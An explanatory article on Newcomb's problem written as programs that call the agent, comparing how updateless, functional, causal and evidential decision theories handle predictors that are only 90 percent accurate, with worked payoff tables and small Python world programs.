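# Imperfect predictors in decision problems written as programs that call the agent

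## Newcomb's problem as a program that calls the agent

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory. A person can "one-box" by taking only an opaque box, or "two-box" by taking both the opaque box and a transparent one that always holds K = $1,000. Before the person chooses, a predictor examines them and forecasts their choice. The predictor puts M = $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the person to one-box, and leaves the box empty if it expects them to two-box. Nobody touches the opaque box after that.

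| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Person one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Person two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969) first discussed it in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. As far as the person knows, Nozick's predictor has never been wrong about their choices, and they are almost certain that it will be right this time too. Nozick didn't give the predictor's accuracy as a percentage, but later writers did. For example, the statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes a remark by the philosopher Arif Ahmed about a version whose predictor is 90 percent accurate.

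Most of the philosophical debate is between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). CDT ranks acts by what they cause. It usually recommends two-boxing, because the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and the second box adds $1,000 either way. EDT ranks acts by the results one should expect given that one performs them. It recommends one-boxing if the predictor is right at least slightly more than half the time, because one-boxing is then evidence that the opaque box contains the million.

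Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the web forum LessWrong, treats the agent as a program and the whole situation, including the predictor and the boxes, as a larger program that runs the agent's code. This allows decision problems to be stated very exactly. The easiest way to write a predictor is to have it run the agent and read the output, and such a predictor is never wrong. It is much less obvious how to write one that is right nine times in ten. Several quite different programs fit that description, and they may not all favor the same choice.

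### A world with two calls

The shortest version of Newcomb's problem in this style comes from Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent is a function, agent(), that takes no input and returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing. The world is another function, world(), that calls agent() and returns the payoff. Slepnev lets the agent read the source code of both. In standard Python, with comments added, the world program is:

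```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000        # the predictor fills the box
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)  # the agent takes the boxes
```

If agent() returns 1, the first call puts $1,000,000 in box2, the second adds nothing from box1, and world() returns $1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, the first call leaves box2 empty, the second adds the $1,000 from box1, and world() returns $1,000. Because both calls return the same value, world() never returns the other two amounts in the payoff table, $0 and $1,001,000.

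Only the comments label one call to agent() as the prediction and the other as the action. The world program uses the return value of agent() in both places.

The function world() takes no parameters, so its code alone fixes what it returns, and it may seem odd to speak of the agent's choice. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) illustrates this by replacing each call to agent() with the code of agent(), which leaves no single element of the program that could be called a control variable. Nesov answers that a result can be fixed without being known. The agent usually cannot work out in advance whether the statement "agent() returns 1" is true, but it can make the statement true by returning 1. Whatever follows logically from the statement then comes true as well, including statements about what world() returns.

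### Dai's formulation

Slepnev's program is a small instance of a more general scheme that Dai (2009) had set out a year earlier in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent is a program S that has access to its own source code. It receives an input X, a string of bits that represents all its memories and perceptions, and must return an output string Y. Dai considers the consequences of S returning Y on input X instead of some other string Z. The most immediate consequence is that every program that calls S on X will receive Y and continue from there.

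To turn consequences into a choice, Dai gives S three further things:

- a list of world programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each of them a program that the universe might turn out to be;
- a utility function U, which assigns a value to every combination of execution histories E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, where an execution history is a full record of how one of the programs runs;
- a "mathematical intuition", which takes a possible output Y and returns a probability distribution P_Y over those combinations of histories.

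S then returns the Y for which the sum of P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …), taken over all combinations of histories, is largest. Often the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another. The utility function then breaks up into a weight wᵢ for each program and a separate utility for each run, and the score of an output becomes

EU(Y) = w₁u₁(Y) + w₂u₂(Y) + …

where uᵢ(Y) is the utility to expect from program Pᵢ if S returns Y. (Money will stand in for utility throughout.) With Slepnev's world() as the only program on the list, the scores are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

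Suppose the agent's list has two programs on it. The agent gives weight p to world() and weight 1 − p to a program in which somebody fills the opaque box whatever the agent chooses. One-boxing earns M in both programs. Two-boxing earns K in world() and M + K in the other program, for a weighted average of K + (1 − p)M. One-boxing therefore has the higher score when pM is greater than K, or when p is above one in a thousand.

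The theory is "updateless" because S never rules out programs based on what it observes. A program that never calls S on X, and whose run does not otherwise depend on S's output, contributes the same amount to every score, so S can ignore it. S does not need to set that program's weight to zero and rescale the rest, as an agent that updates its beliefs in the ordinary way would.

The scheme depends heavily on the mathematical intuition, which Dai leaves unspecified because nobody had a settled account of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that one has not yet worked out. This gap matters most where there is a predictor. Dai's first example, a betting game with a coin toss, contains a function named Omega_Predict ("Omega" is the forum's customary name for a powerful predictor), but the post does not show the function's body. The agent has to examine that body to figure out how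 accurate the predictor is, and anything that makes the predictor fallible would have to be written there.

### Finding the consequences of an output

In Slepnev's program, the simplest way for the agent to find the payoff of each possible output is substitution. Equivalently to the tracing above, the agent replaces both calls to agent() with the constant 1 and runs the program, does the same with the constant 2, and returns whichever constant gave the higher payoff.

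Substitution works as long as the agent can find every place where its output matters. Dai later explained, in a comment on *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010), that S in a world program stands for the agent's actual source code and is not a special symbol meaning "a copy of the agent goes here". So the calls are not labeled, and a predictor might use a program that is equivalent to S but looks nothing like it. Nesov concludes that the agent should have to discover the points of dependence, and that the problem statement should not list them.

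Slepnev's own method does this by searching for proofs. The agent goes through formal proofs up to some maximum length and collects theorems of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". When the search ends, it takes the theorem with the largest U and returns the A that goes with it. For Newcomb's problem two such theorems have short proofs, which use only the text of world():

- if agent() returns 1, then world() returns 1,000,000;
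- if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 1,000.

The agent finds both and returns 1.

This procedure seems to have a flaw. The agent is deterministic and returns 1, so "agent() returns 2" is false, and a false premise implies anything. The statement "If agent() returns 2, then world() returns 5,000,000" is therefore true, and we need to explain what stops the agent from proving it and two-boxing to get five million dollars.

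The reason is that the agent acts on whichever theorem has the highest payoff. Suppose this theorem says that if the agent returns A, world() returns U. The agent returns A, which makes the premise true, so if the proof system proves only truths, world() returns U. The search has found the theorem about $1,000,000, so U is at least that much. But world() returns $1,000,000 or more only if the agent one-boxes, so A is one-boxing and U is $1,000,000. The search therefore cannot find a proof of the five-million theorem, even though the theorem is true. If it did, the agent would two-box and receive $1,000, which would mean the proof system had proved a falsehood.

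Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, makes the protection explicit in a later version. The agent has an imaginary device that can settle whether a given statement has a proof, and it follows a rule called "play chicken with the universe". Under this rule, if the agent can prove that it will not perform some act, it performs that act immediately. A sound proof system can then never rule out an act in advance. Soares and Fallenstein address the general difficulty in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. They call suppositions of this sort counterpossibles, meaning counterfactuals whose premise is logically impossible, and examine two formal treatments, one using graphical models and the other using proof search.

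Reasoning with probabilities is much less reassuring than searching for proofs. A commenter on Slepnev's post considers a world that pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. Suppose the agent's mathematical intuition module assigns probability near 1 to two statements, that returning 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that returning 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent therefore returns 2 and receives 5, which is 995 less than it would have received by returning 1. Yet both statements are true, the first because its premise is false. Checking that the module gives high probability to true statements is therefore not enough to certify it. This is a concern for any predictor whose code is too complicated for the agent to prove much about, because the agent then has only such probabilities to rely on.

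### Outputs and policies

Dai's 2009 theory, now usually called UDT1, chooses an output for the one input that the agent has received. In 2010 Dai found a case that this seems to get wrong, and proposed a repair, UDT1.1, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. Two copies of an agent receive different inputs, say "1" and "2", and each must return A or B. They win a prize only if their outputs differ. A copy that considers only its own input has no good way to choose, because the other copy is reasoning the same way and may well choose the same letter. Under UDT1.1, the agent first chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. Two of the four possible policies win the prize. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same winning policy, and each returns the output that the policy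 assigns to its own input. AlephNeil's summary of UDT, that one should pick the strategy with the best expected utility before conditioning on any observation, fits UDT1.1 better than UDT1. In Slepnev's program the agent has no input, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an output. The difference matters only when the agent sees something before it acts. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions of UDT and ask under what conditions an agent that uses one will keep its properties over time.

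### Why exact calls never disagree

The predictor's call is exact when it runs S itself on the same input that the real agent receives. In Slepnev's program, both calls run S on the same input, so the predictor's call is exact. A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input, so the forecast always matches the act, whatever the code of S. The predictor is therefore 100 percent accurate without the program having to include that as a separate assumption.

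AlephNeil describes the same fact in terms of games. If a predictor's move depends on the player's strategy in this way, the predictor's move is, for the purposes of decision theory, another move by the player, made with the same information. Neal defends CDT and two-boxing against ordinary predictors, but comes close to this view when the predictor is nearly perfect. Neal argues that only a predictor who simulates the person's thoughts could be that accurate, and that someone facing such a predictor cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. If they are the simulation, their choice causes the million to be there, so even CDT recommends one-boxing.

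So the program has no room for a predictor who is right nine times in ten. One commenter on Nesov's post asked how essential it was that the agent be deterministic, and another replied that a full model doesn't need random numbers, because it can use several possible worlds and give each a probability. That reply fits Dai's scheme well, since the scheme already has a list of weighted programs, but it leaves open what those programs should contain. To model an imperfect predictor, someone still has to write code that spoils the forecast after the call, let the agent itself behave randomly, or replace the predictor's call to S with something else.

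### Two meanings of "90 percent accurate"

Writing code for an imperfect predictor requires first deciding what the code should do, because "the predictor is right 90 percent of the time" can describe very different predictors.

Suppose 100 people face the boxes, and 90 of them two-box while 10 one-box. A lazy predictor predicts "two-box" every time without examining anyone. A skilled predictor examines everyone and predicts correctly for nine tenths of each group.

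| | Lazy predictor | Skilled predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 90 two-boxers | 90 | 81 |
| Right about the 10 one-boxers | 0 | 9 |
| Right in total | 90 | 90 |

Both predictors are right about 90 people in 100. But the lazy predictor never fills the opaque box, so every one-boxer gets nothing, while with the skilled predictor nine of the ten one-boxers get a million dollars. The world program for the lazy predictor sets box2 to zero without calling the agent to make a forecast, and calls agent() only once, to see which boxes it takes. One-boxing then earns $0 and two-boxing earns $1,000, so UDT, CDT and EDT all recommend two-boxing.

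A little algebra shows how much the total conceals. Let q be the share of people who one-box, α₁ the predictor's accuracy about people who one-box, and α₂ the accuracy about people who two-box. The overall hit rate is

h = qα₁ + (1 − q)α₂.

For q = 0.1 and h = 0.9 this gives α₂ = 1 − α₁/9, so α₁ could be anything from 0 to 1. A prospective one-boxer therefore can't infer anything about the chance of finding the million from a 90 percent hit rate in such a population. If the population splits evenly, the same hit rate means that α₁ and α₂ add up to 1.8, so neither can be lower than 0.8. If the two accuracies are equal, the hit rate equals their common value however many people one-box.

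The philosopher Isaac Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, took "highly accurate" to describe the predictor's overall hit rate. By Neal's account, Levi argued that the problem then has no determinate solution, because EDT needs the predictor's accuracy given the act, which can't be derived from a high hit rate alone. Neal accepts the distinction but thinks the difficulty is easily avoided by stating the problem in terms of accuracy given the act from the start. That seems right, since a hit rate depends on how the people who play tend to choose as well as on the predictor's skill, and a description of the predictor should cover only its skill.

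Accuracy, written α, means the probability, given the agent's act, that the prediction matches it. It is the same for both acts unless stated otherwise. A predictor with α = 0.9 fills the opaque box for 90 percent of agents who one-box and 10 percent of agents who two-box.

Neal also requires the accuracy figure to hold for the person who is choosing, given everything that person knows, and not only for an outside observer who counts past successes. Someone who knows that the predictor uses age and school grades, and who also knows a private fact relevant to the forecast, might reasonably expect a different accuracy in their own case. A program can therefore reproduce the predictor's record exactly without determining how accurate the predictor is for a particular agent.

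At least six kinds of program could represent a predictor with α = 0.9. The program could call the agent exactly and then introduce a random error, run the agent repeatedly with fresh randomness, or run a simplified copy of the agent. It could also use a weaker reasoner that tries to prove what the agent will do, a different but related program, or a table of statistics about similar people.

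## An exact call followed by a random error

The most direct way to make a predictor fallible is to keep the exact call and spoil its answer afterwards. In Slepnev's notation, where agent() returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, the program is:

```
import random

def noisy_world():
    forecast = agent()              # exact call
    if random.random() < 0.1:       # one time in ten,
        forecast = 3 - forecast     # turn 1 into 2, or 2 into 1
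    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Before the swap, the forecast always equals the act. The swap then happens one time in ten, whatever agent() returned. So the forecast is right with probability 0.9 whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes, as α = 0.9 requires.

The weights in Dai's scheme can replace the random number. We can put Slepnev's world() on the agent's list with weight 0.9, and give weight 0.1 to a program that fills the opaque box only if the agent two-boxes. Both programs are deterministic. Dai treats the coin toss in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in much the same way. The program takes the result of the toss as a parameter, and the agent averages over heads and tails.

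There is also a version with a coin. The predictor runs S with probability 0.8, and otherwise ignores the agent and guesses by tossing a fair coin. It is right whenever it runs S and half the time when it guesses, which makes 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. For a general α, it has to run S with probability 2α − 1. (A predictor that runs S 90 percent of the time and guesses otherwise is right 95 percent of the time, so "90 percent perfect, 10 percent random" does not describe α = 0.9.)

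The table lists the deterministic programs involved, with the weight that each form gives them.

| World program | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | Weight, reversal form | Weight, coin form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast matches the act | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Forecast is the opposite of the act | $0 | $1,001,000 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Box is full whatever the agent does | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
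| Box is empty whatever the agent does | $0 | $1,000 | 0 | 0.1 |

Either column of weights gives an average of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so UDT recommends one-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, draw the reversal form as a graph. Their theory, FDT, ranks outputs by what would follow if the agent's decision function returned them wherever it is computed. In the graph, a separate random node called "Accurate" takes the value "accurate" with probability 0.99 and otherwise reverses the prediction. When an FDT agent supposes that its decision function returns a different output, it also supposes a different prediction, but it keeps the same probabilities for "Accurate". The agent therefore expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing.

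### How accurate the predictor has to be

With accuracy α, one-boxing earns αM on average. Two-boxing earns K for certain, plus M whenever the predictor errs, for an average of K + (1 − α)M. One-boxing is better when

αM > K + (1 − α)M,

which rearranges to (2α − 1)M > K, or

α > 1/2 + K/(2M).

With the standard amounts, the threshold is 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin flip is enough to make one-boxing the better choice. At α = 0.9, two-boxing becomes the better choice only if the sure payment exceeds $800,000.

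The threshold is much older than UDT. David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives it as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the thousand to the million. Lewis was describing where the two standard theories begin to disagree, and he favored two-boxing however reliable the predictor. Neal gets the same $900,000 and $101,000 by applying EDT to a predictor with 90 percent accuracy.

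UDT and EDT give the same figures here because the noise model makes the two numbers they use equal. EDT uses the probability of a full box given the act, and UDT uses the total weight of the programs in which the box is full if S returns that act.

Nozick presumed, in a passage Neal quotes, that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right with probability only 0.6. Neal doubts that everyone would. The claim that everyone should take both boxes conflicts with the noise model, in which one-boxing against such a predictor earns $600,000 on average and two-boxing earns $401,000.

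### Unequal errors

A predictor may be better at recognizing one kind of agent than the other. Let a be the chance that the box is full for an agent who one-boxes, and b the chance that it is full for an agent who two-boxes. The program then needs two error rates, 1 − a after a forecast of one-boxing and b after a forecast of two-boxing. One-boxing earns aM and two-boxing earns K + bM, so one-boxing is better when

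(a − b)M > K.

Equal errors are the special case a = α and b = 1 − α. We can choose a and b freely. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that if a prediction depends on the agent's decision rule, and not on the decision itself, any probabilities for the prediction given the rule are consistent.

Which choice earns more on average depends only on the difference between a and b. Suppose a predictor fills the box for 1 percent of one-boxers and no two-boxers. It is wrong about 99 percent of one-boxers, yet one-boxing earns $10,000 on average and two-boxing earns $1,000. One-boxing is also better if the predictor fills the box for every one-boxer and 99 percent of two-boxers, by $1,000,000 to $991,000. A predictor that always forecasts two-boxing has a = b = 0, so two-boxing earns more.

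Lewis's version of the threshold already covers unequal errors, because it concerns the average of the two accuracies, a and 1 − b. This average exceeds (1 + r)/2 exactly when a − b exceeds r, where r = K/M. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a LessWrong post, uses a similar bound for a one-sided error in a version where the agent sees into the box before choosing. The predictor there always fills the box for an agent who would leave the thousand behind, and fills it for other agents with probability ε. The post assumes that ε is below 0.999, which matches the condition for a = 1 and b = ε.

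If a is at least as large as b, we can write the predictor as a mixture of three deterministic programs: one that makes an exact call, with weight a − b; one that always fills the box, with weight b; and one that always leaves it empty, with weight 1 − a. The agent's output affects the contents of the box only in the program with the exact call, which is why the difference a − b is what counts. For α = 0.9 this is the coin form again, and the exact call has weight 0.8. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when the predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, the interdependence between them is "weakened, but not eliminated", and in the noise model a − b measures how much of it is left.

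### Why mixing does not help

So far the agent has either one-boxed or two-boxed for certain. Suppose instead that it one-boxes with probability p, and that the predictor's call uses the same random bits as the agent, so that the call still returns the agent's actual choice. The average payoff is

p·aM + (1 − p)(K + bM) = K + bM + p[(a − b)M − K].

The payoff is a straight line in p, so the agent does best with p = 1 if (a − b)M is greater than K and with p = 0 if it is smaller. If the two are equal, every p gives the same payoff. With the standard amounts and α = 0.9, the payoff is $101,000 + $799,000p, so an agent who tosses a fair coin to decide earns $500,500 on average, compared with $900,000 at p = 1.

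The same line results if the predictor does not share the agent's random bits but reads the probability p, predicts one-boxing with probability p, and then makes its usual errors. The agent gets the contents of the opaque box under either choice, so its average payoff depends only on how often the box is full and how often the agent takes the thousand, not on whether the box is full when the agent one-boxes.

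The predictor's accuracy, however, does depend on this. Neal mentions a predictor, described by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that fills the box with probability p if it expects the person to one-box with probability p. Neal points out that its accuracy can fall as low as one half, at p = 1/2, where the forecast and the act are like two separate coin tosses. So for a predictor that reads the agent's policy, α is the accuracy only for agents who don't randomize.

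Mixing can help if the predictor responds to p in some other way. If the predictor fills the box whenever p is at least one half, an agent who one-boxes exactly half the time always finds the million and also gets the thousand half the time, for an average of $1,000,500. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses a rule in which the predictor forecasts an action with probability p⁴ if the agent takes it with probability p. An agent who takes an action half the time is predicted to take it only one time in sixteen. With rules like these, the payoff is not linear in p, and the best p may lie between 0 and 1.

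### An implementation with an adjustable predictor

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed an agent that faces a predictor of this kind. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses cannot fully describe the world. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of hypotheses and ranks policies by their worst expected result across the set.

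Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller stakes:

| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

The agent's policy is a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + 0.5(2 − 2α).

This is the coin form of the noise model. The predictor follows the policy with probability 2α − 1 and guesses with probability 2 − 2α. At α = 1 it forecasts one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxes, and at α = 0.5 its forecast does not depend on the agent.

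In each episode the agent calculates the expected reward for each value of p in a list and picks the best. It then draws an action at random from the chosen policy. The program passes both the policy and the action to the environment, which lets the predictor read the policy. Aryal and colleagues varied α between 0.5 and 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes.

The agent one-boxed when α was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below. At 0.55 every policy earns the same. This agrees with the general threshold, since K/(2M) is 0.05 when the large prize is ten times the small one. The payoffs behind the result are easy to calculate:

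| Accuracy α | Always one-boxing earns | Always two-boxing earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

An agent that always makes the better choice does worst when the predictor's accuracy is 0.55. Below 0.55 the agent takes both boxes and finds more of them full as accuracy falls, while above 0.55 it takes one box, which is full more often as accuracy rises.

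The experiment checks the software more than it tests the theory. The agent already knows the payoffs and the value of α, so it has nothing to learn and only needs to find the highest point on a straight line. Infra-Bayesianism's distinctive feature, the worst-case rule, seems to have no effect when the agent already knows the whole problem. The result also doesn't distinguish the agent from EDT, which Aryal and colleagues agree would one-box too. They object that EDT one-boxes for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems.

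An agent that had to learn from experience might not find the best policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied agents that learn a value for each action and favor the actions with high values. They proved that such an agent can settle on a policy only if every action it takes is optimal given that policy. One-boxing fails this requirement against a predictor that reads the policy, because the policy fixes the chance of a full box, and taking the second box then always adds K.

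### When the agent can foresee the error

The calculations above treat the error bit as an event with probability 0.1, but the agent may be able to learn about the bit, depending on how it is generated. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators working on the same sum, one of which goes wrong because a cosmic ray hits its circuits. Nobody would predict that error. The error in noisy_world() is different, because Python's random.random() is a deterministic calculation that starts from a number called a seed. An agent that knows the seed and can read the source code could run the calculation itself.

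A programmer might also use a mathematical fact, and have the predictor err if the millionth decimal digit of π is a particular digit. To an agent that has not worked out the digit, this looks like a one-in-ten chance. Neal gives an everyday example in which a person decides by checking whether the digits of their phone number add up to an even number, and the result feels random until they do the addition.

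Suppose the agent can compute the error bit before it chooses, and the predictor's call still runs S on the same input. The simulated agent then computes the bit too. The agent now has four policies, because it can choose either of its two actions when there will be an error and either when there won't.

| If there will be no error | If there will be an error | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $900,000 |
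| Two-box | Two-box | $101,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $900 |
| One-box | Two-box | $1,000,100 |

The best policy is to one-box when the forecast will be right and two-box when it will be wrong. In the first case, the predictor forecasts one-boxing and fills the box. In the second, the call returns "two-box", the error changes this to "one-box", and the predictor still fills the box. The agent always gets the million, and one time in ten it gets the thousand as well, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,100.

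The predictor is still right nine times in ten overall, since the bit alone determines when it errs. But its accuracy given the act is now 100% when the agent one-boxes and 0% when the agent two-boxes, so the program no longer describes a predictor with α = 0.9.

The reversal form and the coin form also stop being equivalent if the agent can foresee the error. If the agent can tell whether the predictor will run S or toss the coin, it does best by one-boxing when the predictor runs S and two-boxing when it tosses the coin. This earns $1,000,000 in the first case and an average of $501,000 in the second, for an overall average of 0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $501,000 = $900,200. That is only $200 more than always one-boxing, whereas foreseeing a reversal adds $100,100. The agent can exploit a reversal by choosing the opposite of what it wants the predictor to forecast, but it can't influence a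 coin. Anyone who writes "90 percent accurate" into a program therefore has to choose between the two forms if the agent might learn anything about the error.

If the agent has a hint that raises the chance of a reversal from 0.1 to e, one-boxing is still better as long as (1 − 2e)M is greater than K, which means e is below 0.4995. An agent who learns that the predictor will err 40 percent of the time today should still one-box, but the predictor is then only 60 percent accurate. α is 0.9 at the moment of choice only if nothing the agent knows or can work out changes the probability of an error, which is Neal's requirement again.

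### Errors that depend on the agent

The noise model also assumes that the predictor errs equally often about every agent, however simple or convoluted the agent's code. Chris_Leong (2018) objects in the LessWrong post *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* that real predictors do not have the same success rate with all algorithms. Chris_Leong therefore considers it usually implausible to model an imperfect predictor as perfect some percentage of the time and random otherwise, but still thinks people are far more likely to meet an imperfect predictor than a perfect one.

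This is a good objection to the noise model as a general account of fallible prediction. Someone who predicts others by imagining being in their place will do well with people who think similarly and badly with everyone else. But the model can still lead a particular agent to the right decision. UDT compares the possible outputs of one program S, so it needs the values of a and b for S, and the predictor's record with other programs matters only as evidence about those values. If a predictor is 95 percent accurate about seven eighths of all agents and 55 percent accurate about the rest, its overall accuracy is 90 percent, and agents in both groups should one-box.

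The objection is stronger if the predictor is useless with some agents. Suppose it predicts 80 percent of agents perfectly and tosses a coin for the other 20 percent, so that it is again 90 percent accurate overall. An agent who has no idea which group it is in faces the coin form of the noise model and should one-box, which earns $900,000 on average. An agent who knows it is in the unpredictable group should two-box, because that earns $501,000 on average and one-boxing earns $500,000.

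These are the same numbers as for an agent who foresees when the predictor will toss the coin. The coin is now a fact about the agent's own code, and a UDT agent may be unusually able to discover it because it can read that code. Neal notes that a person facing a predictor with 90 percent accuracy might similarly suspect that they belong to the exceptional 10 percent, and that this is much harder to believe at 99.99 percent.

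So the noise model still holds, despite the objection, when the error enters after the prediction and does not depend on the agent, as when a clerk misreads one slip in ten while filling the boxes. It also holds when accuracy varies between agents but the agent cannot tell how predictable it is. When the agent knows its own a and b and their difference is more than K/M, the model's recommendation still holds, but its exact payoffs do not.

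Chris_Leong points out that even a predictor that has an AI's source code is unlikely to know exactly what the AI will observe. Such a predictor runs S on a slightly wrong input, so the call is no longer exact. This causes errors only if irrelevant details of the input affect the choice. An agent that one-boxes on every input it might receive in this situation gives the same answer to both the wrong input and the right one.

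An agent may therefore have some control over how predictable it is. In a reply to Chris_Leong, jessicata argues that an updateless agent will commit to a policy early in "logical time" (after relatively little computation) if doing so raises its expected utility. Even predictors with little computing power could then predict what it will do. If that is right, the error rate depends partly on how the agent reaches its decision, and a fixed error rate of 0.1 added after an exact call cannot represent this.

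## Errors when the agent sees the box or the coin first

In the programs so far, the agent learns nothing about the forecast before it acts. If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see whether the large box holds the million and can respond differently in each case. The problem statement then has to specify which response the predictor forecasts. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to leave the thousand behind after seeing both boxes full.

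The agent S now takes an input, "full" or "empty", and returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing. With a reversal one time in ten, the program is:

```
import random

def transparent_world():
    forecast = S("full")             # exact call
    if random.random() < 0.1:        # one time in ten,
        forecast = 3 - forecast      # reverse the forecast
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
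    act = S("full" if box2 > 0 else "empty")   # the agent looks, then acts
    return box2 + (box1 if act == 2 else 0)
```

There are four policies. The last column shows how often the forecast matches what the agent goes on to do.

| On a full box | On an empty box | Average payoff | At α = 0.9 | Forecast matches the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | αM + (1 − α)K | $900,100 | Always |
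| One-box | One-box | αM | $900,000 | 90% |
| Two-box | Two-box | (1 − α)M + K | $101,000 | 90% |
| Two-box | One-box | (1 − α)(M + K) | $100,100 | Never |

The best policy at α = 0.9 is to one-box on a full box and two-box on an empty one. Taking the thousand from beside an empty box costs nothing, because the predictor never asks about that case. The main rival is to take both boxes whatever they contain. One-boxing on a full box is better when

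αM + (1 − α)K > (1 − α)M + K,

which rearranges to

α > M/(2M − K),

or about 0.50025. The threshold in the ordinary problem is 0.5005, so the margin over a coin flip is half as large here. The reason is that the agent gives up the thousand only when the box is full, which near the threshold happens about half the time.

Suppose the errors are unequal, so that the box is full with probability a if S("full") is one-boxing and with probability b if it is two-boxing. The condition then becomes (a − b)M > aK. If b is zero, this holds for any a above zero. For example, even if the predictor fills the box for only one in a million of these one-boxers, the agent should still one-box on a full box, because it gives up the thousand only when it gets the million.

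*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) observes that FDT does better with transparent boxes, which give it more information, than with an opaque one. In the program, the difference is (1 − α)K, which is $100 at α = 0.9 and zero if the predictor is exact.

### Why CDT and EDT take both boxes

An agent that sees a full box can take $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes, as in the ordinary problem. EDT does too in this case, because the agent already knows the contents and its act is no longer evidence about them. Both theories also recommend taking both boxes when the agent sees an empty box. An agent that follows either theory therefore always two-boxes, which earns $101,000 on average.

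Agents who would two-box on seeing a full box do at least as well as the others whatever they see. If the box is full, they leave with $1,000 more. If it is empty, no agent can get more than $1,000. The large difference in average payoffs comes entirely from how often each kind of agent finds a full box, which is nine times in ten for agents who would one-box on seeing it and one time in ten for agents who would two-box.

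With an exact predictor, no agent leaves with $1,001,000. At α = 0.9, a tenth of the agents who always two-box do, and defenders of two-boxing can argue that these agents would have gained nothing by leaving the thousand behind. This is consistent with UDT, which compares policies from the prior and so also counts the outcomes of the other nine tenths.

CDT and EDT agents would also agree with UDT if asked early enough. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that either agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box on a full box, which at 99 percent accuracy raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor forecasts what the agent does while blindfolded, the agent faces the ordinary problem again, so at α = 0.9 the blindfold would be worth up to $799,000.

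*Mechanised Causal Graphs* finds that FDT and UDT one-box here because they do not update on the full box, not because they let a choice affect a prediction by logic rather than by physical causes. A version of FDT that does update takes both boxes, and a version of CDT that chooses a decision rule without updating takes one.

### A forecast of the act itself

The last column of the table is odd for a predictor that is supposed to be right nine times in ten. An agent with the best policy one-boxes on a full box and two-boxes on an empty one. When the predictor errs with this agent, it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, so the agent two-boxes and the forecast comes true. An observer who compared forecasts with acts would conclude that the predictor never fails with such agents. With agents who two-box on a full box and one-box on an empty one, the same observer would never see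 it succeed.

So in this program α is the accuracy of the forecast about S("full"), which may not be the act that the agent performs. Some published versions of the problem instead say only that the predictor fills the box if it expects one-boxing, which makes the forecast about the actual act. *Mechanised Causal Graphs* shows that such a forecast cannot always be correct, because an agent that one-boxes if and only if the million is absent makes every forecast wrong. If the predictor expects one-boxing, it fills the box and the agent two-boxes, and if it expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and the agent one-boxes.

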